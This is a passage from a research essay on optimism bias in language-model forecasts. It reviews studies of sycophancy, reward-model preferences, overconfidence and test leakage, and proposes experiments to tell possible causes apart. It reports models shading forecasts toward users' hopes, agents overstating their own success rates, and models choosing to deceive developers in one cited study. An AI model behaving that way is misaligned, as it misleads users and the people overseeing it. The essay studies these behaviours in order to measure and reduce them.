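| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
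| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both advisers until they learned the outcome. Their satisfaction with the first adviser then fell by 1.09 points, which shows how far that adviser had raised their expectations above what they got.

However, the customers were the optimistic ones in this experiment. The adviser had the correct product details and misreported them, which is not forecasting. A model trained this way might exaggerate to customers and still give accurate probabilities when asked for them. The experiment also compared ratings before and after an outcome, not forecasts one week and ten years ahead.

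### Base models and their chat versions

A more direct approach is to ask a base model and its chat version for the same probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama did this with eleven pairs, using the 60 scenarios in OptimismBench. The benchmark's score measures a model's lean toward "yes", not its optimism. The score is twice the size of that lean, so the last column halves the published change.

| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change in score | Change in yes-lean |
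|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | +20.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | +7.6 |
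| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | +26.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | −1.4 |

All five Qwen pairs moved down and all four Llama pairs moved up. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias. But models in the same family go through similar post-training, so the eleven pairs in the table are closer to four independent results. Two families moved up and two moved down, so post-training does not push all models the same way.

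Some of the base models' scores are unreliable because these models often don't follow the requested answer format. The researchers' program could parse only 58 to 63 per cent of the answers from the two Llama 3.1 base models and 11 per cent from the Mistral base model, compared with at least 91 per cent from the other base models. Unparsed answers cannot explain the whole Llama pattern, because the two Llama 3.2 models had few of them and their scores moved further than those of the Llama 3.1 models.

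A base model may also produce a readable number that has little to do with the question. The smallest Llama base model's two answers added up to about 66 per cent on average, almost the same total as if it had answered 33 per cent to every question. Part of the jump in score from the base version to the chat version may therefore have come from the chat version having learned to answer the question.

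Even reliable scores would not show whether post-training made the models more optimistic, but the answers behind them could. Half the difference between a model's good and bad answers is t + L − 50, where t is the true chance of the good outcome and L is the model's optimism. The true chance is unknown, but it is the same for the base and chat versions, so subtracting one result from the other leaves only the change in optimism:

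(t + L_chat − 50) − (t + L_base − 50) = L_chat − L_base

Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so anyone could do this calculation. A rise in optimism from base model to chat version would need careful interpretation, because a base model whose forecasts don't depend on the scenarios gives good and bad outcomes the same probability. If good outcomes are in fact more likely, a chat version that interprets the scenarios more accurately will also give them a higher probability than its base model does.

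A rise in optimism after post-training would not show that preference training caused it, because post-training also includes instruction tuning and often rewards for answers that a program can check. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's training put more weight on truthfulness, that Llama's put more on helpfulness, and that Gemma learned from a larger conversational model, but they have not tested this. In the one comparison that used judgements of real research proposals, Ho and colleagues found that a Qwen base model and its tuned version were almost equally lenient.

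### Whose outcome it is, and what the model is asked to do

If preference training taught models to please people, they might be more hopeful about a user's prospects than about a stranger's. Cho and Koshiyama found a difference of less than two points, but they tested only two models and gave them little reason to flatter anyone. The user expressed no hope or opinion, and the standard instructions told the models to act as outside observers and to estimate the probability "regardless of whether it would be a good or bad outcome". A chatbot has much more reason to flatter a founder who says how excited they are about their start-up.

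Llama 3.3-70B's score also depended on the task. It was +36.6 when the model rated the importance of opportunities and risks, but −69.6 when it rated how strongly it would recommend an action and its alternative. In the second task, its two ratings added up to only about 30 out of 200, so it recommended neither course strongly. If post-training had made the model positive about everything, it would not have rated both courses so low. Any effect on forecasts may therefore depend on whether the user asks for a probability, a list of opportunities or a decision.

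### Do raters and reward models prefer good news?

People seem to like those who give them hopeful forecasts. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a randomised trial from 2015 in which 100 patients at a cancer care centre watched two videos of a doctor, played by an actor, talking to a patient with advanced cancer. The doctor gave a more optimistic message in one video, but made the same number of empathetic statements and held the same posture in both. Patients rated the more optimistic doctor as more compassionate (15 against 23, on a scale where 0 is best and 50 is worst). Their ratings didn't measure the accuracy of the forecast, which they had no way to check.

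Training a chatbot on users' approval can affect its tone in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "Love" reactions from its users. Its answers became more positive and cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. A model can sound more cheerful without giving good outcomes a higher probability, though, and could still tell a founder that the start-up has a 10 per cent chance of survival.

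Whether reward models score positive words higher depends on the question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Positive words scored higher than negative ones. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the scores mostly reflected how well each word suited the question.

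The models still showed a slight asymmetry. For the question about the greatest thing, eight of the ten distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, but for the worst thing, only five distinguished more sharply among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models more sensitive to positive language. That sensitivity would be only weak evidence that the models prefer high probabilities of success.

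Their method could directly test whether reward models favour optimistic forecasts. A whole-number percentage forecast has only 101 possible values, so a researcher could score all of them as answers to a question about a good event and then to one about an equally likely bad event. If the highest-scoring forecast was higher for the good event, the reward model would favour optimism that the events' likelihoods don't justify. No published study appears to have done this with reward models or human raters.

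A reward model could get a preference for good news from its raters or from the existing language model that developers usually build it from. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of this base model affected which words scored highly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared preferences derived from Llama and Gemma models and found that Llama's leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma's towards "Love". Hopeful text could thus influence a model twice, through its own pre-training and through the reward model that scores its answers.

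### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief, even when the belief is wrong. It makes forecasts optimistic only if the user is hopeful. If the user expects a business to fail, a sycophantic model is just as likely to agree.

Shapira and colleagues cite a study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. In their own experiment, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

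For most questions, the reward models favoured the correction. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Preference training can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on whether the reward model scores honest answers higher. These were factual questions with known answers, and it may be harder for a reward model to detect that a forecast is too hopeful.

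In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far users can sway a model's probability estimates. They asked nine models the same questions about uncertain events with and without telling them the user's opinion or investment interest. The score is how far the forecast moves towards the user's side, as a share of the furthest it could move. A forecast of 60 per cent, for example, can rise by at most 40 points or fall by at most 60.

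The scores ranged from 9 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to 35 per cent for the most sycophantic model. For a forecast starting at 50 per cent, those scores correspond to shifts of about 5 and 18 points.

People who ask about their own plans are probably hopeful more often than doubtful, so shifts like these would tend to make forecasts of the plans' success more favourable. Phan and colleagues give each model a single sycophancy score, which does not show whether the model agrees with users more readily about the distant future than the near future.

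Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on written rules might avoid the biases of human raters, but other results are less encouraging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did, and that language models acting as judges favoured them more than people did. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of principles that discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still rewarded sycophancy.

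### Confidence after preference training

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides older and more direct evidence that preference training raises stated confidence. Models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied widely before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence rating to one and a low rating to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence only when the answer was good. On a maths test, a Llama model trained with the new reward had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than one trained in the ordinary way,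 and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Since changing the reward reduced the overconfidence, the reward was probably one of its causes.

Overconfidence amounts to optimism about success when an agent estimates its own chance of finishing a task, though not when it makes a forecast about the world. A reward for confidence could therefore help explain why coding agents overestimated their success rates by 30 points or more in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Nobody has compared those agents before and after preference training, and the models in Leng and colleagues' experiments are now old and small.

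If the reward models simply gave more reward to higher probabilities, whatever event the question named, they could also produce a lean towards yes. That would fit the rise in the Llama models' scores on OptimismBench, but not the fall in Qwen's.

### Training on questions that have resolved

Developers can also reward a forecast for being right. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions whose answers were known, using the negative Brier score as the reward. If the true chance is t and the model answers p, its average reward is

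−(p − t)² − t(1 − t)

The model cannot change the second term, so it scores best by answering t. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the penalty, whether the error is optimistic or pessimistic. Training can therefore remove optimism without anyone deciding which events are good.

Detecting the penalty for an overly optimistic forecast takes many questions, however. When the true chance is 50 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores −0.25. A forecast of 60 per cent scores −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it does not, for an average of −0.26. The average difference of 0.01 is small compared with the random variation between outcomes, so it takes about 400 independent questions to reach two standard errors.

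In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise. If a company succeeds against the odds, training rewards any reasoning that gave it a high chance of success, even poor reasoning.

The published results show that training improves accuracy, but not that it reduces optimism. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent in earlier work, but could eventually push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. Xu et al. also cite evidence that adding the Brier score to a reward for correct answers improves accuracy and calibration. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent trained on live questions for eight consecutive days, and the researchers tested each day's version on the same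 500 questions. They tracked Brier scores and calibration error, which don't distinguish overly optimistic forecasts from overly pessimistic ones.

Outcome training also has a limited horizon, because the question must have resolved and the answer must not be in the model's pre-training text. Developers can therefore reward forecasts only as far ahead as the time between the end of that text and the day of training. If the text ends a year before training, they can reward forecasts up to a year ahead. To reward ten-year forecasts, they would need a model pre-trained on no text from the past decade.

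Developers can train a model on questions that will not resolve for years by rewarding it for matching today's prediction market price. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Market prices are less noisy than single outcomes, but if traders are too optimistic about the distant future, the model will learn to be too optimistic as well.

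Outcome training could create an optimism slope. Suppose preference training leaves a model ten points too optimistic at every horizon, and outcome training then cuts this bias to two points for forecasts a month ahead but has no effect on forecasts ten years ahead. The model would be more accurate, but its optimism would now rise by nearly four points for each tenfold increase in horizon. If the model instead learned a general rule, such as discounting companies' claims about their own prospects, its long-range forecasts would improve too and the slope would be smaller.

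## Which experiments would tell the three causes apart?

One study could test all three causes. It would ask copies of a model that differ only in their training the same forecasting questions, and test planning with timed tasks. At every forecast horizon, the questions would have to separate optimism from a tendency to answer yes.

### Writing the questions

Each question asks whether a published figure, such as the price of petrol or the number of people in hospital with flu, will have crossed a threshold and still be past it on a fixed date. The dates are a week, a month, three months, a year and three years away. Each question resolves only on its date, because questions that can resolve early distort the errors.

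Figures can move further in three years than in a week, so the thresholds have to widen with the horizon. For each horizon, the researchers look at past periods of the same length and choose a threshold that the figure had passed at the end of 30 per cent of them. Half the questions concern good events and half bad ones, all with a 30 per cent base rate. If uncertainty pulls a model's estimates towards 50 per cent, it raises the forecasts of good and bad events equally, so the errors cancel when the two are compared.

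Before any model answers, a panel of people rates each outcome as good, bad or neutral for the public as a whole. The researchers drop outcomes that divide the panel, such as a rise in house prices. They keep some neutral ones, such as one team beating another, because optimism cannot explain a model's lean towards yes on those.

Each question has two wordings, one asking whether the event will happen and the other whether it will not. The model answers them in separate sessions, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. With only one wording, a lean toward "yes" could overwhelm the result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models on 568 resolved questions, and they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro did not sort the outcomes into good and bad, so those figures could include some optimism.

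### A worked example

Suppose a model leans toward yes by 5 points at every horizon, and its optimism is 6 points at one week and 12 points at one year. The table shows its answers and signed errors.

| The question asks whether | True chance | Answer, 1 week | Signed error | Answer, 1 year | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a good event will happen | 30% | 41% | +11 | 47% | +17 |
| a good event will not happen | 70% | 69% | +1 | 63% | +7 |
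| a bad event will happen | 30% | 29% | +1 | 23% | +7 |
| a bad event will not happen | 70% | 81% | +11 | 87% | +17 |
| Average | | | +6 | | +12 |

Averaging cancels the lean toward yes and leaves only optimism. A year is about 52 times as long as a week, or 1.72 tenfold steps, so the optimism slope is 6/1.72, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in the forecast horizon.

A study that asked only whether good events would happen would find errors of 11 and 17 points. Its slope would be correct in this example only because the yes-lean is constant. If optimism stayed at 6 points while the yes-lean rose from 5 to 10, the same study would find errors of 11 and 16 points and a slope of 2.9, although the true slope is zero.

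### The regression

With five horizons and many topics, a regression does this subtraction for all the questions at once. Let x be log₁₀(days/7), which is zero at a week and rises by one for each tenfold increase in horizon. Let s be +1 if the question names the good outcome and −1 if it names the bad one. The signed error is then

e = α + βx + s(κ + λx) + ηs(50 − b) + θr + topic + noise

Here α is the model's optimism at a one-week horizon and β is its optimism slope. Similarly, κ is its yes-lean at one week and λ is how much the yes-lean changes with horizon. In the example, α is 6, β is 3.5, κ is 5 and λ is zero.

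Here b is the base rate of the named outcome, in per cent, and η measures how far estimates drift towards 50. The regression multiplies the drift term by s because drift has opposite effects on the signed error for good and bad outcomes.

The last control, r, is +1 if the figure has recently improved and −1 if it has worsened, so θ measures extrapolation. Because extrapolation and the drift towards 50 may both get stronger further ahead, the researchers should also let η and θ vary with x. If β falls to zero once the regression includes these terms, no optimism slope remains for the three causes to explain.

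### How many questions?

The number of questions needed depends on how much signed errors vary, which we can estimate from Brier scores. The square root of a Brier score is the typical size of an error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.152 for a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news. This implies a typical error of 0.39, so a standard deviation of 0.4 is realistic.

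To detect a difference Δ between two horizons, the number of independent questions needed at each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is 0.4 and Δ is 0.05, or five percentage points, n is about 1,000. Halving the difference to 2.5 points raises n to about 4,000. A study with 1,000 questions at each of the five horizons could detect a slope of about two points per tenfold increase in horizon. The two wordings of a question count as one question because they share an outcome.

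This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a single shock can affect many outcomes at once. A recession makes good events fail and bad events happen, which raises the signed error in both cases, so balancing good events against bad ones does not cancel it. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,000 questions are worth 91, and no number of questions about the same period is worth more than 100. The study would have to repeat the questions over about 11 separate periods. That takes 11 weeks for one-week forecasts but 33 years for three-year forecasts.

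Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects and countries helps a lot. If it cut the correlation between questions to 0.001, 1,000 questions would give as much information as 500 independent ones, and two periods would be enough.

Testing more models doesn't solve this problem. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the three models provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models share the same failings, which may be true, but some of the correlation is automatic because all three are scored against the same outcomes. For example, two models that answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

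Asking about the same event at two horizons reduces the number of events needed by far more, because both forecasts share the same outcome, which cancels when their errors are subtracted. If forecasts typically change by 20 points between the two dates, about 125 independent events are enough to detect an average drift of five points.

### Comparing copies without waiting for outcomes

The outcome also cancels when two models answer the same question. If copy A gives a probability of p_A and copy B gives p_B, the difference between their signed errors is

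v(p_A − y) − v(p_B − y) = v(p_A − p_B)

Researchers can ask both copies about 2036 and find out today whether a change in training made one more hopeful than the other, and whether the difference is larger for 2036 than for next week. Comparing the copies also takes fewer questions. If the copies' answers typically differ by 10 points, about 200 independent questions are enough to detect an average difference of two points.

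Without outcomes, though, nobody can tell which copy's forecasts are more accurate. If a copy's forecasts became more optimistic, they may have been too pessimistic before.

### Changing the training text

To test whether hopeful projections in the training text make models optimistic, researchers can take one base model and continue training several copies of it on different text:

- published forecasts alone
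- the same forecasts, with their outcomes in separate documents
- the same forecasts, each followed by its outcome
- an equal amount of unrelated text
- no further text

The second and third copies get the same facts, so a difference between them would show that it matters whether a forecast and its outcome appear together. All the outcomes must come from before the test period.

The experiment needs the copy that gets no further text because continued training can itself change a model's behavior. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) continued training copies of one model on 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of either web text or safety-related text. Another copy skipped this step, and all the copies then received the same post-training. During preference training, the tendency to refuse harmful requests fell about 5.6 percentage points more in the copy that skipped the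 extra text than in the copy trained on web text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) show that a small share of the training text can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested how often each chose a harmful option, such as deceiving its developers. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option in 45 per cent of the scenarios. When about 1 per cent of the text described AI systems behaving well, the rate was 9 per cent. After both models received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent respectively.

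Training each of those models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the new text only during the last tenth of training, so an experiment on forecasts could start from an existing base model.

Their results also show that new text may affect only the subjects it covers. Text about AI systems behaving badly raised the harmful rate from 45 to 51 per cent on those subjects but had no effect on others. A model trained on hopeful company forecasts might likewise become optimistic only about companies, so the test questions should include subjects that the added forecasts do not cover.

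Adding forecasts to the training text can show only that hopeful text can cause optimism. To find out whether it caused the optimism in existing models, researchers would have to remove published forecasts from the original training text and train again. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI in this way, and the harmful rate fell from 45 to 31 per cent.

Testing why optimism increases with the forecast horizon requires a separate comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a model on analysts' earnings forecasts, which become more optimistic further ahead, and another on the same forecasts with the numbers adjusted so that the average error is equal at every horizon. If models learn this pattern from text, only the copy trained on the original forecasts should acquire it.

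### Following a model through preference training

The simplest way to test whether preference training is the cause is to ask each successive version of one model the full set of questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this for sycophancy with 741 versions of 30 models. In most of the models, sycophancy was present before post-training, which then increased or decreased it.

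The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 became more likely to abandon an answer under pressure when its developers added instructions to the later part of the base model's training. The probability, measured relative to a neutral reply, rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. A comparison that began with the finished base model would have missed this rise, so a study of optimism should also include versions from earlier in base training.

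Base models have to interpret both wordings of the questions correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that two base models answered "False" to almost every negated statement, and that post-training corrected this. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models classified all of these statements correctly, so they are better candidates. Researchers can also avoid unreadable answers by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word.

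Tracking a model across versions shows when its optimism changed but not which part of the training changed it. To isolate the effect of raters' preferences, researchers could train two copies of an instruction-tuned model on different preference data. One copy would train on ordinary pairs of answers, and the other on pairs whose preferred and rejected answers are equally hopeful.

Researchers should repeat each training run several times. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used three runs that differed only in their random settings, and found that chance alone changed the measured biases somewhat. They also swapped instruction data between two base models. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that pretraining affects these biases more than instruction data does. The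 swap provides little evidence about preference training.

Researchers can test reward models with answers that differ only in the forecast. Suppose a reward model scores "60 per cent" 0.5 higher than "40 per cent" for a good event and 0.1 higher for an equally likely bad event. Half the difference, 0.2, is the extra score for a hopeful forecast. Half the sum, 0.3, is the extra score for a higher number, which would produce a lean towards yes for good and bad events alike. If the extra score for hopeful forecasts is larger for events in 2036 than for events next week, preference training could make forecasts more optimistic further ahead.

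### Giving agents delays and records

A test of planning would have agents estimate how long tasks will take, then do the tasks in a separate session. The tasks involve between ten minutes and eight hours of work. Some agents estimate their own work, and others estimate how long another agent will need for the same task. In a third version, simulated colleagues have to approve some of the steps. The project's documents state how long approvals usually take, so an agent that leaves out this time is ignoring information it has. The simulation can skip the waiting by moving its clock forward.

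Suppose one task needs ten minutes of work and no approvals, while another needs 100 minutes of work and five approvals that take half an hour each. The second task therefore takes 250 minutes. An agent that counts only its own work is right about the first task and has a signed error of ln(250/100), or +0.92, on the second, so its optimism slope comes entirely from the approvals it leaves out.

Half the agents in each version also see a record of earlier forecasts and actual times for similar tasks. This distinguishes the planning fallacy in the strict sense from a lack of information.

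Researchers could also ask some agents to list the steps before estimating the total time, and ask others for only the total. If listing the steps makes estimates shorter, planning contributes to the error. When agents estimate their chance of success, the researchers should decide in advance whether to compare differences in percentage points or ratios, since the two can show opposite trends.

### What each cause predicts

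| Test | Hopeful training text | Preference training | Planning that omits delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model forecasts events | Optimistic | Not optimistic | Not optimistic |
| Same model after preference training | Little change | More optimistic | Little change |
| Base model reads more forecasts without outcomes | More optimistic | Little change | Little change |
| Reward model compares hopeful and sober forecasts | No preference | Prefers hopeful ones, more so at long range | No preference |
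| Task gains approvals and waits | Little change in error | Little change in error | Estimates become much too short |
| Agent sees record of past overruns | Similar effect with and without waits | Similar effect with and without waits | Helps mainly on tasks with waits |

More than one cause may operate, so researchers should combine the training experiments. They would start with two copies of a model, one trained on forecasts with outcomes and one trained on forecasts without them. They would then train a separate version of each copy on each kind of preference data, which produces four models. The table shows invented optimism scores, in percentage points, for these models under different causes.

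| Cause | With outcomes, balanced pairs | With outcomes, ordinary pairs | Without outcomes, balanced pairs | Without outcomes, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text only | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Preference training only | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both, acting separately | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Both, with amplification | 2 | 5 | 6 | 13 |

If the causes act separately, missing outcomes add 4 points and ordinary preference data adds 3, bringing the score to 9. A score of 13 would mean that preference training amplifies the hopefulness a model has already learned from text, as the mathematics of preference training suggests it could. Researchers can make the same comparison with optimism slopes. They can also test how planning combines with the other two causes by giving all four models the timed tasks.

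### Testing on past events

Researchers can compare copies of a model without waiting for outcomes, but they need outcomes to measure how optimistic a finished model is. To avoid the wait, they often *backtest*, which means asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. If the model learned the outcome in training, though, it makes almost no error in either direction and looks less optimistic than it is.

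A model may have read the outcome in training. Developers publish cutoff dates for their models' training text, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these dates are a poor guide to what a model knows. The study tested models on 2,226 American economic facts, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. Llama 3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023.

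Asking the model what it knows doesn't work either. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of questions correctly, when guessing would have got about 27 per cent right. Yet it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the facts, and it correctly answered 61 per cent of the questions about facts it said it did not know. When Qian and colleagues told it to answer as of a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed.

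*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know when they forecast. Nine models answered questions that had resolved before all of their cutoffs and questions that resolved after them. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the models did far better on the older set. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets.

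The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. In the reasoning-trained models, 98.8 per cent of explanations did not mention later events, but these models had a larger gap than the others. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide a further check, because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that fell after both cutoffs.

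Fake date tests can detect this problem without outcome data. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave three models the US interest rate, growth and inflation for each of 80 past dates and asked for forecasts a year ahead. They then gave the models the same figures but said the date was February 2030. Both times, they told the models to ignore anything they knew from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should make the same forecasts either way.

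All three models failed for all three figures. Given the statistics from November 2008, they forecast lower growth with the real date than with the fake one, because they associated the real date with the start of a recession. The real date would therefore have hidden any optimism about that year. Given the statistics from May 2021, they forecast higher growth with the real date, because they associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

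A model can fail the test without having used the outcome itself. It might know about the months just before the forecast, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, or it might react to the year 2030. When they checked, the models' forecasts varied somewhat with the future date, but usually by much less than the difference between real and fake dates. A second test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, also gave direct evidence of leaks. When Qwen3 forecast inflation from August 2008, it referred to the sharp fall in oil prices that came later that year.

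Outcomes can also leak through web searches. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 41 per cent of them, at least one page revealed the answer, often because someone had updated an old page. On 93 questions with such a leak, a model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks.

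These leaks could hide an optimism slope. About 46 per cent of the pages contained later information when the filter was set to 2021, compared with 27 per cent when it was set to 2025, because older pages have had more time to be updated. If a researcher asks about the same outcome from several past dates, the earliest forecasts will benefit most from leaks. Leaks from training text can have the opposite effect, because they mostly reveal short-range outcomes.

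A fixed archive is less likely than live search to leak facts from after the forecast date. In *Hindcast* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues let models read only a fixed snapshot of Reddit posts written before that date. Filtering search results helps but may not be enough. *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37 per cent of results still stated a later fact after filtering. At that rate, if leaks are independent, a forecaster that reads 50 results for a question has about a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leaked fact may not bear on the question.

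Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is in 2025 and that its questions already have answers can infer that the answer is no. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. Questions written from old news stories are also risky, because the news mostly reports things that happened.

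The safest backtest would use events after the model's release, with archived news and fixed resolution dates. Recent models could only be tested this way at short horizons. For longer horizons, researchers could save a model's weights and ask it about the same events every few months, giving it the latest news each time. Even before the events resolve, the drift in its forecasts would measure how optimism changes with horizon, although a run of good or bad news could also cause drift. But researchers would have to wait for the outcomes before they could measure how optimistic the long-range forecasts are.

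### Consistency checks on unresolved questions

Researchers can check forecasts for consistency without knowing any outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100 per cent, and an event must be at least as likely as any other event that implies it. They scored each inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

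Some checks were good indicators of accuracy. On questions from forecasting platforms, inconsistency between conditional and joint probabilities correlated with the Brier score at up to 0.92, so the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. The check that compares an event with its opposite was less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on questions written from news stories.

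Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still often failed these checks when it forecast related questions separately, although *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reported in 2025 that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100 per cent (a mean squared error of 0.047). The squared error doesn't show whether the sums were too high or too low, so the cause could be a lean towards yes, random variation or both.

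Yuan and colleagues adjusted the forecasts just enough to make them fully consistent, but this improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. They also trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. This improved the score by 9.3 per cent, although it left some inconsistencies in place.

Perfectly consistent forecasts can even be useless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of the checks. In a similar example from *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a system that always gives each of three possible answers a probability of one third passes every check in the paper.

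Consistent forecasts can still be optimistic. Suppose the true chances of a boom, a steady year and a slump are 20, 50 and 30 per cent. A forecaster doubles the chance of a boom, halves the chance of a slump and rescales the results to total 100, which gives about 38, 48 and 14 per cent. These are valid probabilities and pass every consistency check, but they overstate the chance of a boom by 18 points and understate the chance of a slump by 16.

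Checks that compare short-range and long-range forecasts are more useful for measuring how optimism changes with the horizon. Suppose a model gives a start-up a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, provided it has survived until then. Its chance of surviving four years should be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the model's direct four-year forecast is 80 per cent, that forecast is more optimistic than the yearly ones imply, and at least one of them is wrong.

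A model could pass this check and still become more over-optimistic further ahead. If the true chance of survival is 80 per cent a year, the chance of surviving four years is 41 per cent. A model that answers 90 per cent for one year and 66 per cent for four is consistent, but its error grows from 10 points to 25.
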